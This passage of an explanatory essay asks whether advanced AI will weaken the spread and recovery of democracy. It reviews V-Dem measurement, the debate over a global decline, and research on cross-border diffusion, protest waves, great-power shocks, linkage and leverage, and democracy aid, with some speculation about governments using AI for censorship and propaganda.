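# Will advanced AI weaken the ways democracy spreads and recovers?

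## The question, its terms and the argument in outline

A democracy is a regime whose people choose their leaders in free, fair and recurring elections. For most of recorded history, almost no large state was a democracy. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, counted 36 democracies in 1975, a peak of 95 in 2016, and 87 at the end of 2025. Democracy spread partly because people copied neighbours who had got rid of a dictator, and because powerful states rewarded governments that held real elections. It lasted partly because voters, courts and protesters can stop a government that is dismantling the system and undo some of the damage. Governments now use artificial intelligence for surveillance, propaganda and administration. The question is whether that use weakens democracy's ability to spread and recover, strengthens it, or weakens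 it in some countries and strengthens it in others.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

An autocracy is any regime that fails the electoral test. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that are unfair, while closed autocracies hold no meaningful elections. A liberal democracy has fair elections, courts and a legislature that can check the government, and secure civil liberties for its citizens.

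Autocratization is a substantial, sustained loss of democratic qualities, in a democracy or in an autocracy. In a democracy, political scientists also call it backsliding, and democratic breakdown is the point at which a backsliding democracy becomes an autocracy. Autocratization differs from bad government because it concerns whether people can still remove a government, not how well that government performs. A popular and competent government can therefore erode democracy while the economy booms. A cabinet that is corrupt and mismanages public money can leave democracy intact, as long as the opposition can campaign, judges can rule against ministers, and the losers of an election accept the result.

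Diffusion means that one country's regime change makes a similar change more likely in another. It may contribute to a democratic wave, a period in which many countries become democratic within a few years of each other. But a cluster of changes does not prove diffusion. If ten dictatorships depend on the same foreign patron and the patron goes bankrupt, several may fall in one year even if none influences the others. To show diffusion, a researcher has to find that change in one country raised the odds of change in the next beyond the effect of any shock they shared.

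External support is what foreign governments and organisations deliberately do to help democrats or restrain autocrats, through aid, conditions, sanctions, election monitoring or protection. Diffusion can happen without such help, as when protesters copy tactics they saw on a neighbouring country's television. Authoritarian cooperation is the help autocrats give each other, through money, force, technology, legal models or diplomatic cover.

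Self-correction is a democracy's ability to stop and reverse its own autocratization through elections, courts, parties and protest. This differs from never backsliding, so a researcher can learn much more about it from Brazil and Poland, where erosion began and then reversed, than from Denmark, which tops V-Dem's ranking. V-Dem codes a case as a U-turn when renewed democratization closely follows autocratization.

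### How V-Dem measures democracy

V-Dem relies on about 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that these experts mostly rate narrow matters, such as election violence or censorship, rather than how democratic a country is overall. They use scales whose steps have written definitions. On whether an election was free and fair, for example, a 0 means that the official results had little to do with what voters wanted, and a 4 allows for human error but no serious, deliberate distortion. Between five and ten experts usually rate each item, and a statistical model then combines their ratings. The model gives less weight to experts whose scores conflict with their colleagues' scores, adjusts for some experts being habitually stricter than others, and widens the margin of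 uncertainty where experts disagree.

V-Dem builds its Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, from these ratings and a few plain facts. The index has five components: the share of citizens with the vote, whether elections fill the top offices, freedom of association, freedom of expression, and clean elections. V-Dem combines the components once by multiplying them and once by adding them, then averages the two results. Because of the multiplication, one very low component pulls the score down sharply even when the others are high. For example, a country with 0.9 on four components and 0.1 on clean elections has a simple average of 0.74 and a product of about 0.07, which average to roughly 0.40. (This example uses equal weights for simplicity, but V-Dem's own sum weights the components unequally.) A second measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, also covers the courts, the legislature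 and civil liberties.

V-Dem also codes episodes of autocratization and democratization. An autocratization episode begins when a country's score on the electoral index falls by more than 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the falls add up to more than 0.1 within several years. Democratization episodes follow the same rule for rises in the index. Because the rule is cautious, a recent decline may enter the totals only later, backdated to when it began. An episode can also end because a country has become a stable autocracy, which is why Russia and Türkiye are no longer on the list of autocratizing countries.

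### The position at the end of 2025

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that measurement error could change their classification, so the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. About 6 billion people, 74% of the world's population, live in autocracies. That share depends heavily on India, which V-Dem classifies as an electoral autocracy and which accounts for roughly 18 of the 74 percentage points.

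Forty-four countries, with 41% of the world's population, were autocratizing, and 18, with 5%, were democratizing. Seventy-three countries had been democratizing in 1992. The number of autocratizing countries has fallen from a record 50 in 2021, and Nord and colleagues cautiously accept that the wave of autocratization may have peaked. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties by its own method, found a similar slowdown. According to Re: Russia's *Autocracy 2025* (2026), its ratings fell in 54 countries in 2025 and rose in 35, but an average of 52 countries a year have declined over the past five years, compared with 69 a year between 2015 and 2020.

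How far democracy has fallen depends on whether one averages across countries or people. If every country counts equally, the world's score on the liberal index is back to its 1995 level, 10% below its 2012 peak. Weighted by population, the score is back to its 1978 level, 30% below its 2003 peak. The gap comes from the most populous countries. A gain in Timor-Leste cancels an equal loss in India in the country average but barely offsets it in the population average. Nord and colleagues prefer the population average because, they argue, democracy is rule by the people, so what matters is how many people enjoy it. That is a fair reason if the subject is human experience. But diffusion and self-correction happen to countries, so the country average, which shows the milder decline, is the better place to start when judging whether those processes are failing.

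Size still matters indirectly, because a large country may influence many others. The United States is the obvious example. The V-Dem Institute reports that the country's score on the liberal index fell by 24% in a single year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st. None of that fall came from elections, because V-Dem's experts rate a country's elections only in national election years. The first new ratings will come with the midterms of November 2026.

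### Is the decline real?

Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, doubt that the evidence for a global decline in democracy is as good as most people suppose. They set expert ratings aside and collected indicators that take little judgment to code. They reasoned that rulers would be winning more elections if democracy were in retreat worldwide, but found that ruling parties have lost at about the same rate since the late 1990s. Of the 234 leaders who reached a term limit between 2000 and 2018, 60 seriously tried to get around it and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend over time. The one clearly bad sign was that governments were jailing more journalists, although murders of journalists had been falling since about 2008.

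Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between these facts and the expert scores. Rulers may have switched to subtler methods that only an expert would notice, or experts may have become harsher judges after years of alarming headlines. They suspect the second explains at least part of the gap, because successful subtle cheating should have produced more victories for rulers.

V-Dem's researchers answered that the supposedly objective indicators are too blunt. A country can get the top score on several of them and still have room to become much less democratic, and 43% of the country-years in Little and Meng's summary index lack at least a quarter of the indicators. Knutsen and colleagues also tested whether experts had become more pessimistic in general. That should have lowered scores nearly everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 scores fell significantly in only 32 countries,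 rose in 11 and did not move in more than 100. Pessimistic experts should also have lowered their old ratings, but very few experts revised any, and those who did showed no tendency towards pessimism.

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by surveying 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. About half, picked at random, answered a question about the global trend before one about their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), those experts rated their country's democratic trend at 0.31, against 0.35 for the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. The same ordering did make them significantly gloomier about local restaurants. So the prompt affected the experts' mood, but their view of democracy held up fairly well, which counts in V-Dem's favour.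 However, one survey question is a much weaker influence than a decade of news. If all the experts had grown stricter together over the years, comparing two halves of the same panel could not detect it. V-Dem's margins of error could not either, since they reflect disagreement among experts, not a shared drift.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) built country scores from observable facts by a more elaborate method and found no change or, at most, a modest decline. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their reply to critics, Little and Meng point out that nobody has disputed their central finding on electoral competition. They also accept that some countries are backsliding, so the dispute is narrower than it sounds. The most defensible reading is that democracy has eroded seriously in a minority of countries, several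 of them very large, but only slightly in the average country.

The finding that incumbents keep losing elections gives a way to judge AI's effect. If governments censor more and still lose office, one of the main ways democracy corrects itself is working, and incumbents losing less often would be a warning sign. Little and Meng's election series end in 2020, before the current generation of AI systems, so they can serve as a baseline but cannot show any effect of those systems.

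### The argument in four premises

The case that AI undermines the spread and repair of democracy runs as follows:

1. The number of democracies depends heavily on spread between countries and on repair within them.
2. Spread and repair need five conditions: a visible example, outside help, room to organise, voters able to remove rulers, and officials able to refuse orders.
3. Advanced AI weakens those conditions.
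4. Nothing offsets the weakening enough.

If all four hold, democracies will become fewer, and those that break down will be less likely to come back.

The first premise is empirical, and not everyone would accept it. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of theories of how democracy arises and survives, mentions democratic neighbours as a helpful factor but largely leaves them out as less central. On its account, elites shared power because they needed mass armies and educated workers, and democracies lasted because they grew richer, fought better and made better decisions. Automation could remove those needs and advantages, which would threaten democracy even if diffusion turned out to be weak.

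The second premise is also empirical. People must be able to see that those in a neighbouring country replaced their ruler and did not regret it. Foreign governments can pay for monitors or threaten sanctions. Opponents have to find one another before the police find them, and voters must be able to remove a government. When a ruler orders soldiers to fire or clerks to alter a count, some of them must be able to refuse. Countries have democratized without one or another of these conditions, so the premise's "need" is a little strong, but the argument requires only that losing them lowers the odds.

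Researchers can measure what AI tools have done to protest or votes so far, but the third premise is a forecast of what happens once a ruler can do without most clerks and analysts. Advanced AI here means systems able to do most of the analytical, clerical and persuasive work that governments now need people for. The systems of late 2026 already do a good deal of it. They can match faces across camera feeds, sort through more messages than any staff of censors could read, and write fluent propaganda in most major languages. They can also argue with people one at a time, and *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2026), a survey of AI in campaigns, elections and movements, rates them as more persuasive than traditional campaign methods. As agents, they complete long office and programming tasks with little supervision. Officials have adopted AI quickly. In a 2024 survey cited by George and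 Klaus (2026) in *AI and Democracy*, 64% of US federal employees reported using an AI application daily or several times a week. These uses affect state capacity, meaning a government's ability to gather information, carry out decisions and enforce them.

The fourth premise is almost entirely a forecast, and it is the easiest to forget because a list of harms can look like a complete argument. Supporters of democracy have the same technology. George and Klaus describe AI that helps governments consult citizens on a large scale and could widen voter registration and improve public services. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI makes it easier for citizens to force a popular vote, but may also erode the deliberation and trust that make such votes legitimate. Establishing the premise would require comparing what AI does for a ruler with what it does for the people trying to remove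 that ruler. The answer could easily differ between a closed autocracy that controls the network and a backsliding democracy whose opposition can still buy the same software.

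## How democracy spreads from country to country

Diffusion begins with an event in one country, such as a dictator's fall or a first free election. That event can affect politics in another country through several channels.

Democracy spreads most directly by changing people's beliefs. People who dislike a dictator often stay at home because they assume that nobody can beat him, and the fall of a similar ruler next door is evidence that someone can. Elites revise their beliefs too. Many in southern Europe and Latin America used to doubt that a democracy could keep order and protect property, as Gleditsch and Ward (2006) describe in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization*. Such doubts weaken as more countries democratize without disaster and former autocrats keep some influence.

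Opposition movements can also copy tactics that worked abroad. In 2000 Serbia's opposition brought down Slobodan Milošević by combining an election campaign with mass protest, and movements in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan later did much the same. A new democracy may also strengthen activists in other countries by sheltering exiles and introducing activists to people with money and experience. After a neighbouring regime falls, some officials may conclude that their own government should negotiate while it still can, and others that it should shoot protesters sooner than the fallen regime did. The same event can therefore embolden an opposition and make a regime more repressive, and we cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

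### Neighbours and the odds of a transition

Democracies tend to be near other democracies. Gleditsch and Ward calculate that, since 1815, a randomly chosen country has had a probability of about 0.75 of being a democracy if most of its neighbours were democracies, and 0.14 if most were not. But rich countries also tend to be near other rich countries, so wealth, rather than democracy spreading across borders, could explain the pattern.

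To separate the two explanations, Gleditsch and Ward modelled changes of regime year by year. Their main analysis covers 1951 to 1998. They classed a country as a democracy if it scored at least 7 on Polity, an older scale than V-Dem's. For each country and year, the model estimates the chance that a democracy becomes an autocracy or that an autocracy remains one. That chance can depend on domestic conditions (income, economic growth, civil war and years of peace), the share of democracies within 500 kilometres and worldwide, and whether a neighbour is democratizing. If domestic conditions alone explained the clustering, the estimated effects of neighbours should have fallen to roughly zero once the model included those conditions.

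They did not. The more democratic its neighbourhood, the less likely an autocracy was to survive, and a transition next door lowered its chances further. Income helped existing democracies last but did little to bring new ones about. Democratic neighbours appear to protect democracies too. (One sentence in the article says that they make breakdown more likely, but the estimate it cites is negative, which in this model means less likely.)

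An autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy in any one year is below 1.5% overall. For an otherwise typical autocracy, it exceeds 10% when more than three quarters of the neighbours are democracies, and it is higher still if one of them has just democratized. Over five years, an annual chance of 10% adds up to about 41%, compared with about 7% for an annual chance of 1.5%. The chance barely changes until about half the neighbours are democracies, and then it rises steeply. So if a mostly democratic region lost several democracies, its remaining autocracies would become much less likely to democratize, while a similar loss in a mostly autocratic region would change little.

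*Diffusion is no Illusion* (Brinks and Coppedge, 2006) reached a compatible result for 1972 to 1996 with a different test. It found that countries tended to move towards the average level of democracy among the states on their borders, whether that made them more or less democratic. Diffusion can therefore weaken democracy as well as strengthen it, and a democracy surrounded by autocracies would tend to become less democratic.

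Similarity between regimes may also matter more than distance. Goldring and Greitens (2019) argue in *The importance of regime similarity to explain democratic diffusion* that dictatorships often break down along networks of similar regimes. It makes sense that a military junta's opponents would learn more from the fall of a junta on another continent than from the troubles of a neighboring monarchy.

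### Activists and allies

Neighbourhood effects do not show who helps democracy spread across borders. *Activists Against Autocrats* (2021) examines one possibility, organisations that campaign for social or political change in several countries at once, such as Amnesty International and Greenpeace. Their number grew from fewer than 200 in 1961 to nearly 1,800 by 2011. Some directly helped resist dictatorship. Servicio Paz y Justicia, a human rights network that began in 1974, had opened eight national chapters in Latin America by 1982. Its coordinator helped form the Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo, who protested against Argentina's junta.

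The study covers 1953 to 2013 and scores each country by the average level of democracy in the countries whose activists belong to the same organisations as its own, weighted by the number of memberships they share. For example, a country that shared 60 memberships with a democracy scoring 0.9 and 40 with an autocracy scoring 0.4 would get 0.7. The researchers compared countries with themselves over time and found that moving from an unusually low score to an unusually high one went with a rise of about 0.2 on V-Dem's electoral index. The number of organisations in a country made no such difference, which suggests that what mattered was contact with people who lived in democracies.

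However, a government that is already easing its control will let more of its citizens join foreign groups, so causation could run the other way. When the researchers controlled for how democratic a country had been before, the links with electoral democracy and clean elections were no longer statistically significant, but the links with freedom of association and expression remained. The networks also did not predict changes in scores from one period to the next. On this evidence, foreign contacts probably help activists gain more freedom to organise, but the case that they bring about fair elections is weak.

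Democracy may also spread through contact between armies. Cranmer, Desmarais and Campbell, in *The Contagion of Democracy Through International Networks*, found that democracy spread through defensive alliances and not through other intergovernmental organisations. They suggest that officers who work with colleagues from democracies come to accept civilian control of the army, which makes them less willing to defend a dictator. Their example is Guatemala, where President Jorge Serrano removed the checks on his power in 1993. The army forced him out within days, after protests and sanctions from other states in the Americas. The statistical link with alliances cannot show what officers were thinking, but it suggests that democratic influence from abroad may reach the people who carry out orders as well as protesters.

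### A democratic neighbour or a recent transition?

*A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves* (Houle, Kayser and Xiang 2014), a draft of the article published in 2016 as *Diffusion or Confusion?*, argues that if democracy comes in waves because countries copy each other, studies should measure recent transitions nearby rather than old democracies nearby. Mexico, for example, democratized in 2000 next to the United States, which had been a democracy for generations. Many studies would count this as evidence of diffusion, although nothing had just changed in the United States that could explain the timing.

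Houle and colleagues tested this on 125 autocracies between 1875 and 2004. In the draft's results, the share of neighbours that were democracies strongly predicted democratization. The change in that share over the previous one or two years predicted it only at the loosest conventional level of significance, and the change over three years did not predict it. They call the effect weak and short-lived, but "uncertain" would describe the one-year effect more accurately, because its estimate was at least as large as the one for the share itself but much less precise.

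More importantly, they split a transition into the fall of the old regime and the choice of a new one. In a given year, about 8% of autocracies collapsed, and nearly a quarter of those became democracies. (Collapse includes coups that replace one dictator with another.) Having democratic neighbours had no detectable effect on whether an autocracy fell, but it made a fallen autocracy much more likely to become a democracy. If half of its neighbours had democratized in the past year, the chance was about even.

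Economic trouble predicted regime collapse. In a severe contraction, the yearly risk of collapse rose to about 10%. Because political turmoil might cause slumps rather than result from them, Houle and colleagues also used rainfall, which no government controls, to isolate changes in growth that politics had not produced. Growth still affected whether regimes collapsed, and neighbouring countries still affected only what followed a collapse.

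Economic crises cluster much as transitions do. An autocracy had an 8% chance of being in a growth crisis when none of its neighbours was in one, and a 68% chance when all of them were. Dictatorships that sell the same crops or borrow from the same banks tend to run out of money together, and then can no longer pay their supporters and police. Latin America had 12 transitions between 1979 and 1986, when debt crises were spreading through the region. Losing a shared great-power patron can produce the same clustering.

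Foreign examples would plausibly matter more after a dictatorship collapses than before. While the dictatorship stands, the ruler and the opposition both learn from events abroad, and the effects may cancel out. Once it has fallen, the old elite no longer commands the police, and people who want democracy can point to working democracies abroad.

Houle and colleagues disagree with Gleditsch and Ward about whether a democratic transition in a neighbouring country helps to topple a ruler, but they agree that autocracies with many democratic neighbours are more likely to become democracies. This is the best-supported part of the case that democracy spreads between countries. The process is slower and depends more on circumstances than the usual comparison to falling dominoes suggests.

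### Protests that spread, and protests that only seem to

*Why Democracy Protests Do Not Diffuse* (Brancati and Lucardi, 2019) used daily records of democracy protests around the world between 1989 and 2011, and found that protests were not significantly more likely to start in a country after protests in neighbouring ones. This challenges popular accounts of diffusion, which usually treat protest as the main way democracy spreads. Brancati and Lucardi's short account of the research, *Is Political Protest Contagious?*, adds that the result held across four data sets and three definitions of a neighbour. It also held whether the neighbouring government had given way or cracked down. They argue that people protest about conditions at home, which a foreign protest does not change.

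Henry Hale's *How Should We Now Conceptualize Protest Diffusion and Regime Change* offers a domestic explanation for the famous waves of protest and regime change. When people expect an unpopular ruler to leave office soon, rival factions start competing for the succession, partly through protest. Several neighbouring countries can reach that point at about the same time without copying one another.

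Bunce and Wolchik (2019), in *Findings in Search of a Controversy and in Need of More Data*, reply that no serious scholar ever claimed such diffusion was common. They have a point, since an average over 23 years could easily hide a rare but very important wave, and tactics may spread even when protests do not.

Bamert, Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2015) studied how protests spread during the Arab Spring, covering 20 countries in the Middle East and North Africa from December 2010 to April 2011. They paired each country with every other and recorded whether protests in one followed protests in the other. Protests that had removed a ruler were much more likely to be followed by protests elsewhere, especially in the first couple of weeks. Neither the distance between two countries nor the similarity of their political systems or populations made a difference. People were copying successful protests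 before anyone could know what they would lead to. These results depend heavily on Tunisia and Egypt, the only two countries in the study where protests succeeded, but case studies of the same months suggest the same pattern.

Revolutions hastily copied from other countries have a poor record of establishing democracy. *Arab Spring* (Weyland 2012) compares the uprisings of 2011 with those of 1848, which crossed Europe within weeks and achieved little lasting democracy. It argues that people in 2011 gave too much weight to Tunisia's dramatic success and overestimated how much their own countries resembled it. Tunisia was the only country to come out of the Arab Spring as a democracy, and its president, Kais Saied, began dismantling that democracy in 2021.

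In *Diffusion Dynamics in European and Latin American Democratization* (2009), Weyland argues that the growth of political parties changed how people learn from other countries. Ordinary people began to follow leaders who knew more and could wait for a good moment, so challenges to rulers spread more slowly in the twentieth century but succeeded more often. Chile's transition in the 1980s is one of his examples. The speed of diffusion is therefore a bad measure of how well it works.

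Fast waves also fail because rulers adapt. Gunitsky (2014), in *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring*, gives this as one reason democratic waves almost always roll back, along with the break-up of the broad coalitions that win revolutions. Rulers can prepare most easily when they can predict the danger. For instance, disputed elections set off the "colour revolutions" in Serbia, Georgia and Ukraine, and autocrats know in advance when elections are due.

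Political scientists call these preparations diffusion-proofing. The governments of Russia and China took similar precautions after both the colour revolutions and the Arab uprisings, even though the two waves posed quite different threats to them. Force can serve the same purpose. According to *Why Communism Did Not Collapse* (2013), the killing of demonstrators in Beijing in June 1989 kept that year's upheaval from reaching communist regimes outside the Soviet sphere. This claim can't be tested directly, but it suggests that crushing a protest in one country can discourage protest in others.

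### The youth-led protests of 2024–2026

Recent youth movements are hard for every theory above to explain, because they looked like a wave but occurred in countries with little in common. In the summer of 2024, students in Bangladesh turned a campaign against job quotas into an uprising, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India. In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms. Young people protested against the ban and against corruption, police shot and killed some of them, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day. Later that month, protests over water and power cuts began in Madagascar. An army unit joined the demonstrators in October, President Andry Rajoelina fled, and Colonel Michael Randrianirina took power.

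Elsewhere, governments made concessions and stayed in power. Kenya's president withdrew a tax bill in June 2024, and Morocco's government promised more money for health and education in the autumn of 2025.

Protest symbols and methods clearly spread between countries. Protesters in Indonesia, Nepal and Madagascar all flew a pirate flag from the Japanese comic *One Piece*. Nepalis used Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, to debate who should lead an interim government, and young Moroccans organised on it a few weeks later. These symbols and methods spread by phone and short video across thousands of kilometres, so a study limited to neighbours within 500 kilometres would have missed them.

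It is much harder to say whether the protests themselves spread. Each had a domestic trigger, and all these countries had many young people who lacked good jobs and were angry about corruption. Hasina's fall may have encouraged Nepalis, whose uprising may in turn have encouraged people in Madagascar. But common grievances would have produced a similar sequence even without such influence, and the shared flag shows only that people had seen one another's videos.

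The political results differed. Bangladesh had an interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus, then held an election in February 2026 from which the authorities barred Hasina's party, the Awami League. Nepal had an interim government under a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, and voted in March 2026. But Nepal already chose its leaders in competitive elections, so its uprising removed a government rather than an autocracy. Madagascar got a military ruler who promised to hold elections later. Bangladesh is therefore the best candidate for democratization among the three, but it is too early to know whether the change will last. These results fit Houle and colleagues' view that the fall of a government and the arrival of democracy are separate events with separate causes. They also fit Weyland's warning about movements without strong organizations, though three countries are far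 too few to settle either point.

### What AI could do to a foreign example

The data in the statistical studies above end between 1996 and 2013, so any claim about how AI affects the spread of democracy between countries is conjecture. The studies still help in judging these conjectures, because they indicate when a foreign example has an effect.

Automated censorship is the most obvious threat. Governments have long been able to jam a radio station or block a newspaper, but news of a foreign uprising now arrives as thousands of clips, jokes and screenshots, which human censors struggle to catch. AI can recognise a scene, or a slogan in many languages, and remove it within seconds. If Bamert and colleagues are right that people mostly imitate a successful uprising within a couple of weeks, delaying news of a neighbour's revolution for a month might be enough to stop it spreading.

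But protests that hastily copy an uprising abroad usually fail anyway, so this kind of censorship might prevent many protests without preventing many transitions. There is better evidence that democratic neighbours influence what replaces a fallen regime, and that influence would be harder to stop. By then the old government has lost control of the censors, and people have known for years what the neighbouring countries are like. To prevent this, a ruler would have to mislead people about those countries for decades. That seems possible in a closed autocracy that controls the network, but much less likely where people travel and have relatives abroad.

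AI translation, by contrast, could help people learn from movements abroad. The Arab Spring spread mainly among countries that share a language, while the movements of 2024–2026 relied heavily on images. A student in Madagascar can now read what Nepali activists wrote about forming an interim government, as well as watch footage of their parliament burning. In principle, this allows the slower, better-informed learning that Weyland associates with success, but people may not use it that way. In 2011, anyone who read Arabic could find out how Egypt's army differed from Syria's, yet many Syrians still hoped that their soldiers would behave like Egypt's.

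Fabricated footage could mislead people about whether a ruler has fallen or about what happened afterwards. A fake video of a president fleeing the country might bring crowds onto the streets, and a government might dismiss a real video as fake. Neither deception is likely to last, because many independent sources can confirm within days whether a president has gone. It is harder to check whether people in a neighbouring country are glad that their president went. A long campaign of fake footage showing riots and bread queues there could persuade viewers that democracy had ruined the country. I think this is the more serious danger, because a foreign example won't inspire people who believe it ended badly.

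AI might also speed up diffusion-proofing. Within a day, a security ministry could use it to compare a foreign movement's methods with messages at home, list the groups most likely to copy them and draft new restrictions. However, rulers have seldom fallen because they lacked analysis. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, had four weeks to respond after Tunisia's ruler fell, and he lost power largely because the army would not fire on the crowds. Quick restrictions can also backfire. When Nepal's government banned social media, the ban brought young people who had been complaining online onto the streets.

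## How powerful states support democracy abroad

A powerful state can spread its form of government without trying, because people abroad credit its wealth or victories to its institutions and want the same. It can also press foreign rulers by offering or withholding aid, trade, loans or membership of an organisation such as the European Union. And it can help those rulers' opponents directly, for instance by training election observers or paying for independent newspapers. Both pressure and direct help require a state to have something others need and the will to use it to promote democracy. A state can lose either the means or the will while keeping the other, and AI affects the two quite differently.

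### Sudden changes among the great powers

Gunitsky argues that many democratic waves begin when a great power suddenly rises or collapses. Such a shock can make many countries democratize at the same time even if none copies another, and neighbours' influence may then spread democracy further.

His book *Aftershocks* (2017) describes three ways the winner's regime spreads. A rising power can impose it, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945. It can offer inducements, as the United States did through the Marshall Plan, its postwar aid programme for Western Europe. Other countries may also imitate a successful power even if it does little to encourage them, as new European states did after the United States helped to win the First World War. Autocracy can spread in the same ways. The Great Depression damaged the reputation of American democracy, and Germany's quick recovery in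 the 1930s made fascism look like the better system, although Germany never became as powerful as the United States. Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019) debated the book with him in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*.

In *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective*, Gunitsky (2018) counts thirteen democratic waves from the late eighteenth-century revolutions to the Arab Spring. He sorts them by whether they began with a change among the great powers or with contacts across borders, and by whether outside or domestic events set their timing. The waves of 1848 and 2011 happened without a great-power shock, but those after the two world wars and the Soviet collapse followed one, and Gunitsky thinks such shocks are the stronger force.

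The end of the Cold War fits the theory least well. Kyle Lascurettes, who reviewed the book, checked the index it uses to measure national power and found that the Soviet Union scored higher than the United States in the mid-1980s and lost very little before 1988. Its score fell most steeply between 1990 and 1992, after most of Eastern Europe's communist regimes had collapsed. Moscow's domestic reforms and its decision to stop propping up those regimes by force came first, so the regime changes helped cause the loss of power. Gunitsky accepts that Soviet reform may have caused the shock, but replies that other countries reacted much as they had to earlier shocks.

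That answer works for Africa, where one-party states lost a patron and a model, whatever the reason for the loss. It is less convincing for Eastern Europe, because the theory uses Soviet decline to explain the fall of the regimes there, and their fall was part of that decline. The index also gives weight to measures such as steel and soldiers, so it probably overstated Soviet power. Even so, the Soviet Union was still a superpower with most of its army when its decision not to use that army set off a democratic wave.

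American policy in Latin America changed in a similar way, without any jump in American power. Schenoni and Mainwaring's *US hegemony and regime change in Latin America* examines all 37 transitions to democracy and all 27 democratic breakdowns in the region between 1945 and 2010. During the Cold War, Washington supported some coups, including those in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973, and opposed others. It favoured at most 12 of the 27 breakdowns. After 1977 it backed democracy much more consistently. The State Department could lower a dictatorship's human rights rating, which put the country's aid and loans at risk, and ambassadors there encouraged the opposition. Only five of the breakdowns came after 1978.

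Schenoni and Mainwaring judge that American embassies were relatively important in 22 of the 37 transitions, though less so in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, which had the largest economies. They also find that the embassy supported democratization in all 37. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because diplomats who waited to see who was winning would produce the same pattern. Some cases are more persuasive. In the Dominican Republic in 1978, soldiers stopped the count while the opposition candidate was ahead, and American pressure helped restart it.

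### Why pressure works in some countries

*International Linkage and Democratization* (Levitsky and Way, 2005) uses two terms to explain why the same pressure succeeds in one country and fails in another. Leverage is a government's vulnerability to outside pressure, particularly from the West. It is low if the country is large, rich or nuclear-armed, if another power will support its ruler, or if Western governments want something from the country, such as oil, more than they want it to democratize. Linkage is the density of a country's ties to the United States, the EU and Western-led institutions, including ties through trade, migration, education and the media.

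Levitsky and Way argue that leverage, meaning Western power to pressure a government, is rarely enough without linkage, meaning close ties between that country and the West. A ruler who needs a loan can hold one passable election, collect the money and carry on as before. Where ties are close, people abroad notice this, and many people at home have something to lose if relations with the West suffer. Exporters want Western markets to stay open, officials may have studied in the West, and families may depend on money from relatives there.

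Slovakia had both linkage and leverage. In 1997 the EU left it out of the first group of membership talks because of the conduct of Vladimír Mečiar's government, and the following year Slovak voters gave a majority to parties that promised to put this right. *Linkage, Leverage, and the Post-Communist Divide* (2007) finds the same contrast on a larger scale. Central and south-eastern Europe had high linkage and leverage, and countries there democratized even when domestic conditions were poor. In most of the former Soviet Union both were weaker, and democratization failed unless there was strong domestic pressure for it.

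But rulers have some control over these ties. *External Influence and Democratization* (2014), which compares Russian and European influence in Ukraine and Belarus, argues that local elites act as gatekeepers who can strengthen or loosen their country's links with an outside power. A ruler who sees that Western universities and charities are producing opponents can send students elsewhere and expel the charities. Ties therefore restrain rulers most when the rulers notice the danger too late or depend too heavily on the ties to cut them.

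International organisations have another limitation. *How International Organizations Support Democratization* (Poast and Urpelainen, 2015) covers democracies between 1965 and 2001. Some young democracies have become so secure that dictatorship is practically impossible, while others could collapse in a single crisis, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. The paper's statistical model therefore uses data on which democracies survived to estimate both the chance that a democracy has become secure and the risk of collapse for one that has not. The model also accounts for some democracies being readier than others to join organisations.

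Membership of international organisations made a democracy more likely to become secure, especially after military rule, but did not reduce the risk of collapse while it was still insecure. Poast and Urpelainen argue this is because organisations can train officials and help governments coordinate, but have no troops to send against a coup. They did not study whether membership brings about transitions to democracy, though they cite earlier research which found that it can. The EU also loses its greatest leverage, the promise of membership, once a country joins. Hungary joined in 2004 and began backsliding in 2010.

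### What democracy aid achieves

Democracy aid is money for elections, courts, parties, civic groups and the like, rather than for roads or clinics. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) used to be one of the largest donors. According to *Sponsoring Democracy*, its yearly allocation for democracy grew from $121 million in 1990 to $722 million in 2003 (in constant 1995 dollars), when it made up about 9% of the agency's assistance.

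In *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2003*, Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and Seligson (2007) tested whether American democracy aid made recipients more democratic. They measured democracy on a 13-point scale derived from Freedom House's ratings and allowed for each country's existing trend. An extra $10 million in a year raised a country's score by about 0.26 points, while American aid for other purposes had no detectable effect. But the average country received only $2.3 million a year, which by this estimate would raise its score by 0.06 points. Measured on a common scale, aid also had a smaller effect than the level of democracy in the surrounding region.

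Aid could look more effective than it was if Washington sent more money to countries that were already becoming democratic. Washington sometimes did the opposite. Poland stopped receiving this aid because it had succeeded, while Egypt got $30–50 million a year despite its low democracy score. To separate cause from effect, Finkel and colleagues looked for measures that were linked to aid budgets but did not directly affect democracy. One was how often the *New York Times* mentioned a secretary or assistant secretary of state in connection with a country. This measure may not fully meet that condition, because a secretary of state who takes an interest in a country may also threaten its ruler. However, a method that did not rely on this assumption gave a similar result. Across the main tests, $10 million in aid raised a country's democracy score by between 0.18 and 0.31 points.

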